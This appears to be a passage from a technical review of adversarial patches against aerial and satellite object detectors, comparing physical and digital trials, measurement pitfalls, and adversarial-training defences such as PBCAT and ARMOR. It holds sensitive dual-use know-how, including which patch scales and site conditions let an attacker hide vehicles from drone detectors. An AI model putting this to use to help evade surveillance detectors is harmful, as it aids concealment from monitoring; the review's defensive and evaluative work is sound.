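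*ColorFD* tests an attack that sticks four small squares of plain colour on an aircraft. A search program chooses their positions and colours by repeatedly querying the detector, so the attacker needs the detector's output but not its parameters. For the physical test, the team cut the squares from paper in 75 colours and stuck them on model aircraft, including a Boeing 777 and an Airbus A380. YOLOv5u missed every model aircraft that carried the squares, even though the colours were slightly wrong and the squares were slightly out of place on the curved surfaces.

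Plain squares have little fine detail to lose, which may have helped them survive printing. But the camera stayed in one position at one angle. Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, which optimised decals for single pictures, showed that a pattern is much easier to find when it has to work in only one view rather than many. The test gives no success rate over changing views, and it had no control patches in other colours.

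The physical tests by Lian and colleagues have the same limits as other scaled-down scenes. Shrestha and colleagues cite a later argument by Lian and others that physical attacks are better compared in simulation, because nobody can hold outdoor conditions steady enough. That is reasonable for ranking attacks, but a defender still needs an outdoor test to find out whether any of them works on a real vehicle.

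### Outdoor results that appear in two papers

Woo and Lee report outdoor results that match those of Du and colleagues, so theirs does not appear to be a separate third trial. They describe tests on a side street from about 40 m and in a car park from 60 m, with a grey, a white and a blue car. All eleven score ratios are identical to those of Du and colleagues to three decimal places. Woo and Lee's frame counts, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, equal the sums of Du and colleagues' frames with and without patches.

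Woo and Lee's outdoor results come from Du and colleagues' trial, so they can't confirm it. The table's caption credits Du and colleagues, but the surrounding text describes filming "three vehicles under our control", and a reader could easily take this for a new experiment. The digital results are new, because Woo and Lee optimised their own patches. Their comparison between digital and physical performance therefore uses two different sets of patches.

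Because of this duplication, Shrestha and colleagues cite the same few minutes of video as evidence on both sides. They cite Du and colleagues as reporting that printed patches transfer to the physical world, and Woo and Lee as one of "two independent studies" that make a gap between digital and physical results more plausible. A team reviewing this literature should count two outdoor trials with full-size vehicles, one positive and one negative.

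Woo and Lee's digital tests replicate Du and colleagues' fairly closely. Their optimised roof patch removed 72.6% of the objectness score on the street, compared with 71.2% in the earlier work, and their strips removed 85.5%, compared with 81.4%. Random patches on the roof removed 29% in both studies. This suggests that another group can reproduce the composited results, but it isn't evidence of how printed patches perform in sunlight.

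### How much a random patch does by itself

Woo and Lee also tested patches of random colours with the same size and position as the optimised ones. The table compares some of their results with two from *ColorFD*, which used random noise for the same purpose. The last column gives the random patch's effect as a share of the optimised patch's effect.

| Test on image files | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Share due to random patch |
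|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, roof, mAP | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Woo and Lee, strips on three sides, mAP | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% | 59% |
| Woo and Lee, strips on two sides, mAP | 56.2% | 39.7% | 10.9% | 37% |
| Woo and Lee, roof, objectness lost | 0% | 29.1% | 72.6% | 40% |
| Woo and Lee, strips on three sides, objectness lost | 0% | 20.7% | 85.5% | 24% |
| *ColorFD*, YOLOv5u, aircraft missed | 1.5% | 3.0% | 70.8% | 2% |
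| *ColorFD*, Faster R-CNN, aircraft missed | 3.9% | 11.3% | 95.1% | 8% |

A rectangle of random colours on the roof caused nearly three-quarters of the drop in mAP shown in the top row. A study that reported only the first and third numbers in that row would make the optimised patch seem responsible for the whole drop. Woo and Lee write that the drop comes mainly from the optimised patterns "rather than by simple occlusion or patch placement alone." Their objectness scores support that claim, but their mAP figures for the roof patch don't.

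The two measures can differ because mAP also depends on where the detector places its boxes. If a random rectangle covers much of a car's roof, the detector may still be fairly confident that something is there but draw a box that no longer matches the true one, which scoring counts as an error. A defender worried about a hidden vehicle should care more about the lost confidence, since a slightly misplaced box would still bring an analyst to the right spot.

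The *ColorFD* figures suggest that optimisation can account for almost all of a patch's effect. One reason is that the *ColorFD* search fits the squares to each aircraft in each picture, while Woo and Lee used one patch for every car in the scene. Another is that the optimised squares are plain colours but the control is noise, which blurs towards a single average shade when the network or the camera merges neighbouring cells. Squares of random plain colours would have been a fairer comparison.

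An experiment by Woo and Lee suggests that comparing a patch with noise alone can overstate what an intricate pattern adds. They varied a penalty that makes patches smoother, using the strips around the car. The strips lowered the objectness score by 33% with no penalty and by 81% with a moderate one. With the strongest penalty, the strips became almost a single colour but still lowered the score by 47%, more than twice as much as strips of random colours did. These strips aren't a true control, because the optimiser had chosen their colour.

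In the car park, Du and colleagues' random patches lowered the objectness score by 51% when composited into pictures. Their printed, optimised patches lowered it by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one, so there is no evidence that optimisation helped on those two cars. The evidence is better on the street, where the printed roof patches lowered the score by at least 66% and composited random patches by only 29%. Those two figures were calculated slightly differently, however, and only filming a printed random patch on the same cars on the same day could settle whether optimisation helped.

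Controls also help separate the effect of a patch from the effects of weather and light. Artificial snow, rain, fog and changes of light cut the mAP of Woo and Lee's detector from 56.2% to 34.2% without a patch. A team that tests patches only in bad weather and compares the result with a clean picture in good weather would wrongly attribute that loss to the patch.

### A conclusion that depends on the measure

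Du et al. and Woo and Lee both optimised patches on pictures with artificial weather, hoping to make them work better outdoors. Woo and Lee conclude that adding the weather weakened the attack. Their objectness scores support that conclusion but their mAP figures contradict it, as these results on pictures without added weather show.

| Patch position | mAP, ordinary patch | mAP, weather-trained patch | Objectness lost, ordinary patch | Objectness lost, weather-trained patch |
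|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 6.0% | 4.1% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| Strips on three sides | 7.5% | 4.9% | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Strips on two sides | 10.9% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 66.5% |

A lower mAP means a stronger attack, so the weather-trained patch was stronger by mAP but weaker by objectness in all three positions. The same happened when Woo and Lee added weather to the test pictures, so the two measures disagreed in all six comparisons. Woo and Lee discuss only the objectness results when they explain why weather training fails, and suggest that fog and rain blur the patch and send the optimiser conflicting signals.

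Du and colleagues' weather-trained patches did worse by both average precision and objectness. The reversal in Woo and Lee's results may come from something specific to their setup, or from chance, because every mAP in the table is so low that a few boxes could change the order. The loss in objectness on the roof, nearly 19 percentage points, is harder to dismiss. A defending team should choose its measure from the attacker's goal before it sees the results. If the goal is to hide a car, the measure should follow that car's score at the threshold the operator uses.

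### Why the two outdoor trials disagree

The trials by Du and colleagues and Hartnett and colleagues differ in many ways, and neither team changed one factor outdoors while holding the others fixed. Nobody can therefore attribute the disagreement to one cause with certainty, but some explanations fit the evidence much better than others.

The type of detector is probably a minor factor. Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, which predicts boxes in one step, and Hartnett and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. But Hartnett and colleagues' patches worked well against Faster R-CNN in image files, and Faster R-CNN was the easiest of three detectors to fool in the digital tests of *ColorFD*. If Faster R-CNN were especially resistant to patches, the resistance should have appeared in these digital tests too.

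The patches were also trained to do different things. Du and colleagues lowered the highest objectness score in the image, which directly helps to hide a car. Hartnett and colleagues raised the detector's total loss, and the easiest way to do that was to create false boxes on the patch. They acknowledge that such a patch on a roof would not hide the vehicle even if it worked perfectly, and they put it there so that they could film it against many backgrounds. The difference in objective explains why the detector still found the Jeep, but not why the false boxes failed to appear.

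Du and colleagues' training images matched their test scenes much more closely than Hartnett and colleagues' did. Du's team optimised patches on hundreds of pictures of the street and car park where they later filmed, taken from the same heights. Hartnett's team used satellite, aircraft and drone images from other places. But one of their collections was shot in the California desert by the same operator with the same kind of drone as in their outdoor test, and patches trained on it did no better outdoors than the others. A patch also worked when they pasted it into a desert picture. These results suggest that unfamiliar scenery was a secondary problem.

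The scale of the patch is the most convincing explanation. Du and colleagues' software pasted each patch at roughly the size of the printed sheet. Hartnett and colleagues printed their satellite-trained patch about 40 times too small, and in their resizing test an error of about 10% had been enough to remove the effect. They also flew two to three times as high as Du and colleagues, which makes pixels coarser for a given camera. The phone pictures fit this explanation, since the false boxes came back in close-ups where the patch filled much of the frame.

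Du and colleagues also used more kinds of random transformation during optimisation, and Hartnett and colleagues say that doing the same might have improved their own result. Without the right scale, however, better augmentation would probably have failed too.

On this reading, the negative trial is strong evidence that a patch copied from a digital experiment and printed at a convenient size will not work from the air, but weak evidence about an attacker who gets the size right. The positive trial shows that such an attacker can succeed at 40 to 60 m, given full knowledge of the detector and pictures of the site taken from the right height.

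Those conditions are easier to meet if the attacker controls the site. Someone who wants to hide vehicles in their own yard can fly a drone over it as often as they like. Hiding a vehicle that has to cross unfamiliar country would be harder, and neither team's results show how well a correctly scaled patch would work there. A threat model for a drone-based detector should therefore separate vehicles parked on the adversary's own ground from vehicles on the move, and treat the first as the better-supported threat.

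### No trial has used images from orbit

All of these tests used cameras on drones, on buildings or near scale models, and none photographed the patches from a satellite. Du and colleagues placed their cameras no more than 60 m from the cars, yet conclude that their work shows a "palpable threat" to the networks that process satellite imagery. Hartnett and colleagues trained one detector on satellite images but ran it on drone video. Czaja and colleagues used satellite images, but their patches existed only in software.

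A satellite camera would record Du and colleagues' roof sheet in about 11 pixels, through the whole atmosphere instead of a few dozen metres of air.

An orbital trial would also produce far fewer images. Du and colleagues collected more than a thousand frames of the car park with patches in place in about 43 seconds. A satellite normally gives one usable picture per pass, and cloud spoils some of those. Getting even the 21 pairs that Shrestha and colleagues had would take many passes, and the cars, patches and weather would have to stay comparable throughout. The cost and time required may be enough to explain why no team has published an orbital trial.

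A team that defends a satellite detector has no field evidence yet for or against small printed patches on vehicles. It has only the patch's pixel count and simulations to go on, and both suggest that an A0 sheet on a car roof would have little effect from orbit. By contrast, an airliner 60 m long spans about 200 pixels at 30 cm per pixel, roughly the size of the larger aircraft in the pictures on which *ColorFD* succeeded, and an attacker could cover several square metres of it with one colour. No one has tried this with a real aircraft and a real satellite, so a threat model that includes it should record it as untested.

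## What robustness to pixel changes says about attacks from the ground

No team has photographed printed patches from orbit, so defenders of satellite detectors have to judge most threats from digital tests. In these tests, detectors commonly still find most vehicles after a norm-bounded attack that changes each colour value by at most 8 steps. Whether this result is evidence of robustness to paint or printed sheets depends on how the test images compare with the images that someone on the ground could cause the camera to record.

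### When robustness carries over

Let $x$ be the image the camera would record of the unaltered scene. Let $S(x)$ be a set of altered versions of $x$, such as all those within a norm bound, and let $G(x)$ be the set of images the camera could record after the attacker has changed the scene. Suppose the detector gives the correct output for every image in $S(x)$. Then it also withstands the ground-scene attack if

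$$G(x) \subseteq S(x).$$

If every image in $G(x)$ lies in $S(x)$, the detector gets the image right even when the attacker uses the best pattern. If some images in $G(x)$ lie outside $S(x)$, the detector may or may not get them right, and the team can find out only by testing.

A norm bound does cover the faintest attacks from the ground. A pixel records an average, so a sticker that is 150 steps brighter than the roof and fills 5% of a pixel raises its value by 7.5 steps. At 30 cm per pixel, that sticker is a square 6.7 cm wide. A detector that withstands every 8-step change also withstands such stickers, as long as no pixel contains more than one. In Sentinel-2 images, whose sharpest pixels are 10 m wide, even an A0 sheet covers only 1% of a pixel and can't shift it by more than 3 steps. The bound easily covers that change, but those images are too coarse for finding cars.

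### An 8-step bound and an 11-pixel patch

The L2 norm measures the total size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing $n$ values by $c$ each gives an L2 norm of $c\sqrt{n}$. The table applies this formula to a colour tile of 640 by 640 pixels, the 15 by 6 pixel car and the A0 roof sheet, which has the area of 11 pixels at 30 cm per pixel.

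| Change | Colour values it can alter | Largest shift per value | Largest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-step bound, whole tile | 1,228,800 | 8 steps | 34.8 |
| 8-step bound, inside the car only | 270 | 8 steps | 0.5 |
| A0 patch on the car | 33 | 255 steps | 5.7 |

Over the whole tile, the norm-bounded attacker can make a total change six times as large as the patch can, but on the car itself the patch can make a change eleven times as large as the bound allows. Each attacker can make changes that the other can't. A sheet that shifts one pixel by 100 steps exceeds the bound, and a faint pattern over the whole tile extends beyond an 11-pixel patch. A detector could therefore withstand every attack of one kind and still fail against the other.

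Enlarging the bound doesn't solve this. An L2 bound of 5.7 would allow every 11-pixel patch, but it would also let the attacker shift each of the car's 270 values by 89 steps. That is enough to make many grey cars match the tarmac, and the label "car" would then be wrong, as the label "lorry" is for a lorry under a perfect net. An infinity-norm bound of 255 steps would allow every patch, but also every other possible image.

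The patch set, in which the attacker may put any values inside a masked region, suits a printed sheet. Ink, paper and glare then matter much less, because the set already includes whatever values they produce. But the mask has to be large enough. An A0 sheet typically touches 20 pixels at this scale, not 11, and JPEG compression works on blocks of at least 8 by 8 pixels, so changing one pixel can alter its neighbours. If a team pastes 11-pixel patches into finished tiles, images of the real sheet will fall slightly outside the team's patch set.

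### Transfer between attack types on classifiers

Training can also help against attacks outside the set, but only experiments can show how much. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) used either norm-bounded adversarial training or randomised smoothing to harden networks that recognise faces or traffic signs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. They then attacked the networks with patches, patterned spectacle frames and stickers on stop signs, all added by software.

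The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly. For the norm-bounded column, the bound rose in stages to 16 steps during training.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Norm-bounded training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, norm-bounded attack of 8 steps | 0% | 73.6% | – |
| Faces, patch on 5% of the image | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% |
| Faces, patch on 10% of the image | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
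| Traffic signs, norm-bounded attack of 8 steps | 24.7% | 86.8% | – |
| Traffic signs, patch on 10% of the image | 58.6% | 70.2% | 68.2% |
| Stop signs, stickers | 25.0% | 42.5% | 62.5% |

Norm-bounded training worked well against the attack it was designed for. Against the two face patches, the network did worse with this training than with no hardening. The training helped on the traffic signs, but more than half of the stop signs with stickers still fooled the network. The stop-sign row covers only 40 images, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

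Wu and colleagues concluded that the norm bound was a poor match for physical attacks. They rejected the explanation that norm-bounded attacks were too hard to learn from, because the hardened networks did resist those attacks. It was also possible to defend against the stickers, since a network that they trained on pasted rectangles classified 90.5% of the stickered signs correctly.

Other researchers had found similar problems in 2019, mostly by comparing different kinds of pixel-level change, though this work is now mainly of historical interest. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reported that training against elastic deformations, which warp an image, could transfer poorly to other attacks and sometimes made the network more vulnerable to them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defined pairs of "mutually exclusive"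 changes, for which robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. In tests on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, it also found a trade-off when networks trained on several types at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that training on all the attacks, or on the worst of them for each image, did not reliably give the best worst-case result, and proposed a single attack that combines the types at each step.

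A simplified example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a car differs from the tarmac only in that its windscreen is 100 steps darker over 11 pixels and the rest of it is 5 steps brighter over 79 pixels. An attacker with a patch can cover the windscreen in tarmac grey, which leaves only the 5-step tint. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can add the same tint to empty tarmac. The two images are identical, so no detector can report a car in the first and nothing in the second. Real cars have many more features, so a detector may be able to resist both attacks, though perhaps not as well as either one alone.

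### Transfer between attack types on detectors

More recent results on detectors are more favorable to norm-bounded training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on pictures of people. The attacks were a patch that covers part of the person and two kinds of patterned clothing, one with a repeating texture and one that resembles camouflage. Software added all three to the pictures, and the attacker knew the whole network. The table gives average precision for people, from 0 to 100, first for a detector with ordinary training and then for one trained against norm-bounded changes.

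| Detector | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 56.1 | 0.2 → 30.5 | 0.3 → 39.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 → 29.9 | 0.0 → 30.1 | 0.1 → 17.7 |
| DN-DETR (built on a transformer) | 2.4 → 23.5 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 2.8 → 0.1 |

The scores rose in six of the nine cases, sometimes by a lot, even though none of these attacks stays within a norm bound of a few steps. But the same kind of training nearly halved FCOS's score against the patch and left DN-DETR unable to find people in either kind of clothing. A team can't assume that a gain on one detector will carry over to another.

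Li and colleagues write that norm-bounded training outperformed every defence in their comparison that did not use adversarial training, even though those defences were designed for physical attacks. Their results support this for the clothing, but against the patch two of those defences scored higher (64.4 and 57.1) than norm-bounded training (56.1).

Training on patches alone carried over even less. A Faster R-CNN they trained on square patches scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the ordinary detector, and under 2 against both kinds of clothing. Their standard training patches could shift each colour value by at most 64 steps, so training didn't cover the full-strength patch attack either. When they added faint noise over the whole image during training, the three scores rose to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. Noise within a norm bound can therefore be a useful part of training even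 if the bound contains no realistic patch.

These are ground-level photographs, in which a person usually fills far more pixels than a car does at 30 cm per pixel. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARMOR* that, for cars seen from above, adversarial training on pixel changes addresses the wrong weakness. They say pixel-level noise exploits irrelevant features such as the background and moves an image off the data manifold, the small subset of all possible images that look realistic. They liken a patch on a car roof to an attack that stays on the manifold, because the patch changes the object itself. They write that pixel-space training defends "only 'unrealistic' background perturbations".

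Li and colleagues' results contradict that claim as worded, because their Faster R-CNN, trained against norm-bounded perturbations, became much better at finding people wearing patterns it had not trained on. It is also unclear why a garish printed rectangle should count as realistic. The evidence from both classifiers and detectors fits a more modest claim, that resistance to faint noise is no substitute for a test with patches.

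### Printing a pixel-level attack

An attacker could also try to print a norm-bounded pattern and let a camera record it. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, tested printed patterns on models that decide whether a ballot bubble is blank or filled. They assumed an attacker who controls the ballot printer and adds faint noise to the bubbles. The researchers altered 144,000 bubbles under six kinds of norm constraint, printed them on a laser printer and scanned them. Six election-security experts judged how much noise would go unnoticed and settled on 16 steps for the infinity norm.

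The table gives the share of bubbles each model classified correctly, first from the image file and then after printing and scanning. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Model | Infinity norm | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |
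| Linear model | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |

The infinity-norm attack fooled VGG-16 every time with digital images but never with printed ones. Of the three attacks, L1 was the weakest on VGG-16 before printing and the strongest after. Printing weakened the attacks only slightly on CaiT and the linear model. For those two models, a score near 50% usually means that the model still got every bubble of one type wrong.

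Kamal and colleagues also found that the attacks that survived printing were not the ones the printer reproduced most faithfully. An attack that changed a single pixel had the smallest average error between intended and printed noise, but fooled none of the four models once printed. A defender therefore can't use print quality alone to predict which pixel-level attacks will survive.

The scans passed through a noise-removal network before classification, which may have erased some of the attacks, so the results apply to the system as a whole. In other respects, ballots are a much easier case for the attacker than overhead images. The paper lies flat in a scanner, software aligns each bubble with the original, and there is no haze or change of viewing angle. If a faint pattern can disappear under those conditions, a successful norm-bounded attack on a satellite tile is weak evidence that anyone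 could reproduce it with paint.

### When a failed attack is only a weak one

Any robustness score depends on the attack that produced it. An attack searches $S$ for the most damaging change, and it may settle on a lesser one, $\hat{d}$, for which

$$L(\theta, x + \hat{d}, y) \le \max_{d \in S} L(\theta, x + d, y).$$

Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit on accuracy against a perfect attacker, and stopping the attack early can make that limit much too high. Wu and colleagues attacked one of their hardened face networks with changes of up to 16 steps in pixel value. The network classified 31.5% of faces correctly after 7 iterations of projected gradient descent, but only 9.6% after 20.

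An attack can also be weak because it ignores the defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ran physical tests with 30 types of patch and a phone camera 3 to 9 m away, and found that the defences LGS and NAPGuard effectively eliminated a printed patch. Li and colleagues optimised their patches with each defence in place. Under that attack, a detector scored 24.1 with LGS, compared with 37.3 with no defence, and one with NAPGuard scored 47.0. The two sets of tests used different patches and conditions, but the difference in results suggests that an attacker who knows about either defence can beat it more easily.

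Wang and colleagues test roof patches with a transfer attack to judge whether a defence is practical and, as a stress test, with a white-box attack that takes the defence into account. A team that has run only the transfer attack has learned little about an adversary who obtains a copy of its detector.

Sometimes the optimiser fails. Shrestha and colleagues used identical settings to attack two networks that share most of their design. Over 3,000 steps, the attacker's loss, which should fall, fell by 12% on one network and rose by 8% on the other. Anyone who scored the resulting patches without checking the loss could easily have mistaken the second network for a robust one.

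Comparing nested sets of permitted patterns is a simple way to check for such failures. If one set contains another, the best attack from the larger set can't be weaker on the images used to optimise it. When Shrestha and colleagues optimised decals for only 400 steps, attack success peaked at the middle of five nested levels of restriction. The peak disappeared at 3,000 steps, which suggests that the short runs had not fully optimised the less restricted decals.

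### What each digital result supports

The table sets out what a team can infer from four common results about an attacker who can change only the scene.

| Result | What follows | What does not follow | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pixel-level attack succeeds | Faint changes to the file can alter the detector's output | Paint, cloth or paper could produce the same effect | The attack sets values across the whole tile, and printing or imaging may erase them |
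| A pixel-level attack fails | If the attack was strong, the detector probably withstands changes on the ground that stay within the bound, such as a thin layer of dust | The detector withstands patches, paint or nets | These shift some values by far more than the bound |
| A composited patch succeeds | The detector has a weakness to a pattern of that size in that place, so the pattern is worth printing | The printed pattern would work | The software may have used the wrong size, or left out ink, shadows and viewing angle |
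| A composited patch fails | If the attack was strong and could use any values in the region, a printed sheet that fits the region will probably fail too | Larger sheets, other positions, nets or decoys would fail | Their images lie outside the tested set |

Bai and colleagues cut the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers with a pattern that covers the entire image, so even this strong pixel-level attack belongs in the top row.

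Researchers disagree about how much to conclude when a composited patch fails. Li and colleagues consider digital tests sufficient because printing errors and changes in lighting usually weaken an attack, so a defence that holds on image files should hold even better outdoors. Woo and Lee conclude that testing should not rely solely on digital experiments, because strips and roof patches ranked differently outdoors than on image files.

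Printing doesn't always weaken an attack. In Du and colleagues' street trial, one printed roof sheet did better than the composites had predicted. A defence can also do worse on real photographs for reasons unrelated to the attack's strength. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that PAD, a defence that finds and removes patches, did well on image files but fell behind many others in the physical tests because it tended to mistake people for patches. In aerial images, an equivalent error would be erasing a lorry because its load looked like a patch.

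## Choosing the attack to train against

A team can rely only on resistance it has trained for or measured, so it has to decide which altered images the detector will see during training. For overhead imagery, the options differ mainly in the inner step of adversarial training, which produces the altered image. That step can search for a faint change to the whole tile, optimise a patch on each vehicle, paste in patches of random colours, or sample pictures of nets, paint and dummies from a collection.

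### Norm-bounded training

A detector's loss has one part for classifying each object and another for locating its box, and a change that raises one may lower the other. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, therefore attacked the two parts separately. For each training image, they started from a random point within 8 intensity levels of the original at each pixel. From there they took one step to raise the classification loss and, separately, one to raise the localization loss, then trained on whichever resulting image had the larger total loss. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, used one perturbation to attack every object in the image at once and weighted the loss so that common classes did not dominate.

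Zhang and Wang's training raised the detector's mAP from 0.3 to 28.5 against an attack they had not trained on. But on unaltered images, mAP fell from 72.1 to 48.0 on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 everyday classes, and from 39.8 to 27.8 on COCO. Wang and colleagues, who developed ARMOR, reported a 36% loss on VOC, which matches the average of four versions of Zhang and Wang's method. The version that Zhang and Wang recommended lost 33%.

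RobustDet, the network in Dong, Wei and Lin's *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy but failed a later test of its robustness. It judges whether an image is altered and uses different weights for altered and unaltered images. Dong, Wei and Lin reported a score of 41.5 under attack. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked the released network again with the same 8-step bound but smaller steps within it, and the score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of a detector with no defence. The comparison in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still ranks RobustDet above adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, so a team should check whether a survey's figures come from before or after the 2023 test.

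Li, Chen and Hu traced much of the accuracy loss to the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Developers usually pre-train it on a large collection of ordinary photographs before they train the detector. The table shows the effect of starting with an adversarially trained backbone instead. The scores are average precision for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, and the attack raises the classification loss within an 8-step bound.

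| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Norm-bounded, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Norm-bounded, adversarially pre-trained backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 |

On COCO, with the better backbone and a 4-step bound, average precision on unaltered images fell by 38% for small objects (from 24.3 to 15.0) and by 23% for large ones (from 52.6 to 40.7). COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, and a car in an image at 30 cm per pixel covers about 15 by 6. The loss on overhead imagery is therefore likely to be closer to the figure for small objects.

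The computing needed for adversarial training depends on the inner step, which searches for the perturbation. Li, Chen and Hu report that a full search by projected gradient descent took 20 times the training time. They used free adversarial training instead, which updates the perturbation and the network's weights from the same pass and produces models that resist attacks about as well. This method does not supply an adversarially pre-trained backbone. Public ones exist for common designs such as ResNet-50, but the YOLO detectors used in several of the overhead studies have custom backbones. Li and colleagues left YOLO out of their *PBCAT* experiments because they found no adversarially pre-trained versions of those backbones.

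Adversarial training may have failed if a good robustness score collapses when the tester uses smaller steps or more of them, as RobustDet's did, or if the detector starts to miss small vehicles in ordinary images, which an average over all object sizes can hide. According to *LipSSD* (2026), adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, one perturbation size and one loss, which may limit its protection against other attacks.

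### Patches optimised during training

In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues make the inner step of training follow the attacker's procedure. They put a patch at a random place in each chosen object's box, because the network could learn to find the box from a patch that always sat in the same place. They divide the patch into 64 small squares, keep the half where a change would affect the loss most, and add noise of up to 4 steps over the whole image. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the network also trains on unpatched objects.

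Earlier methods, built for classifiers, would be very slow on a crowded tile. One of them tries $t$ positions and then takes $k$ optimisation steps for every object, so an image with $n$ objects needs $n(t+k)$ passes through the network. With 100 cars, ten positions and ten steps, a single training update takes 2,000 passes, compared with one for *PBCAT*. Training Faster R-CNN with *PBCAT* took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for norm-bounded training.

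On photographs of people, training on the mixture of patches and noise gave an average precision of 77.6 under a patch attack, and 60.2 and 56.4 against the two kinds of patterned clothing, compared with 56.1, 30.5 and 39.6 for norm-bounded training. When Li and colleagues kept half of the squares at random instead of choosing them by their effect on the loss, the scores fell to 59.0, 14.2 and 47.0. Much of the benefit therefore comes from how the squares are chosen. The gains varied by network, and on FCOS the mixture raised the score under the patch attack only from 53.9 to 58.0.

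Training on the mixture lowered the score on unaltered photographs by less than one point, from 96.2 to 95.4. The drop would probably be larger for cars seen from above. The detector trained against norm-bounded attacks lost only 0.3 points on these photographs, but the same training recipe had lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 12.9 points across COCO's 80 classes. People in the foreground of a photograph are easy to find, so a detector can become much less capable without missing many of them.

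The size of the training patch also matters. In the best *PBCAT* runs, the side of the patch was 28% of the box's diagonal, or about 1.4 m on a car seen from above. When Li and colleagues doubled the side length, the score under the patch attack fell from 78.3 to 63.4, and the score against one kind of adversarial clothing halved. They suspect that a patch this large destroys the information about the whole object, and on a car it would be 2.7 m across, which is wider than the car.

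At 30 cm per pixel, the 1.4 m patch is less than five pixels wide, which is too small to divide into 64 squares. A satellite team that adopts the method has to simulate the sensor's blur and then optimise the few pixels directly. In a drone image at 5.6 cm per pixel, the same patch is about 24 pixels wide and each square is 3 pixels wide.

A team can also optimise the patches beforehand and train on the resulting library. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) made 25 patches in 113 hours on one graphics card, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one. They then trained a YOLOv5 detector on COCO pictures, half of which contained patches from a library of 50.

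| Test of the detector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mAP at an IoU of 0.5, unaltered images | 0.658 | 0.655 |
| Attack success, patches from the library | 0.621 | 0.162 |
| Attack success, patches optimised against the new detector | 0.621 | 0.588 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the training significantly improved the detector's inherent robustness. The last row doesn't support that, because an attacker who repeats the optimisation recovers almost the whole effect. The detector had learned the patches in the library, and it scored far higher on pictures with those patches than on unaltered pictures (0.755 compared with 0.468 on the stricter mAP). This suggests that the test pictures, as well as the patches, overlapped with the training set.

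### Random patches and ARMOR

The inner step that takes the least computation is to fill a rectangle with random colours and paste it on the vehicle. Training the detector to find the vehicle anyway prepares it for an object on the roof, but it never trains on a pattern designed to exploit its weaknesses.

ARMOR, by Wang and colleagues, is the most direct evidence on how this works for overhead detectors. They designed it for teams with few labelled pictures. Raw aerial footage is plentiful, but every site has its own camera angle, height and light, so someone has to label its pictures by hand. Their main data were the side-street pictures of Du and colleagues, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The detector was YOLOv3, which had already trained on COWC. They made ten copies of each training picture, added simulated weather or changes of light at random, and trained in three phases:

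1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the site's pictures.
2. Fine-tuning on pictures in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and each car has a patch of random colours in the middle of its box.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of the blacked-out pictures and pictures with their original backgrounds, again with random patches.

The third phase is included because a network trained only on black backgrounds may learn to classify anything that isn't black as a car. None of the phases needs labels beyond the bounding boxes required for ordinary training.

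The table gives the cars' average objectness score, which Wang and colleagues call confidence. The fine-tuned detector was trained on the same pictures and simulated weather as ARMOR, but without black backgrounds or random patches. The attacker optimised the transfer patch on the undefended detector and the white-box patch on the finished detector.

| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
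| Side street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, transfer patch | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street, white-box patch | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Side street, printed transfer patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone over a car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone over a car park, transfer patch | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone over a car park, white-box patch | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv11n, no patch | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
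| YOLOv11n, patch made for YOLOv3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
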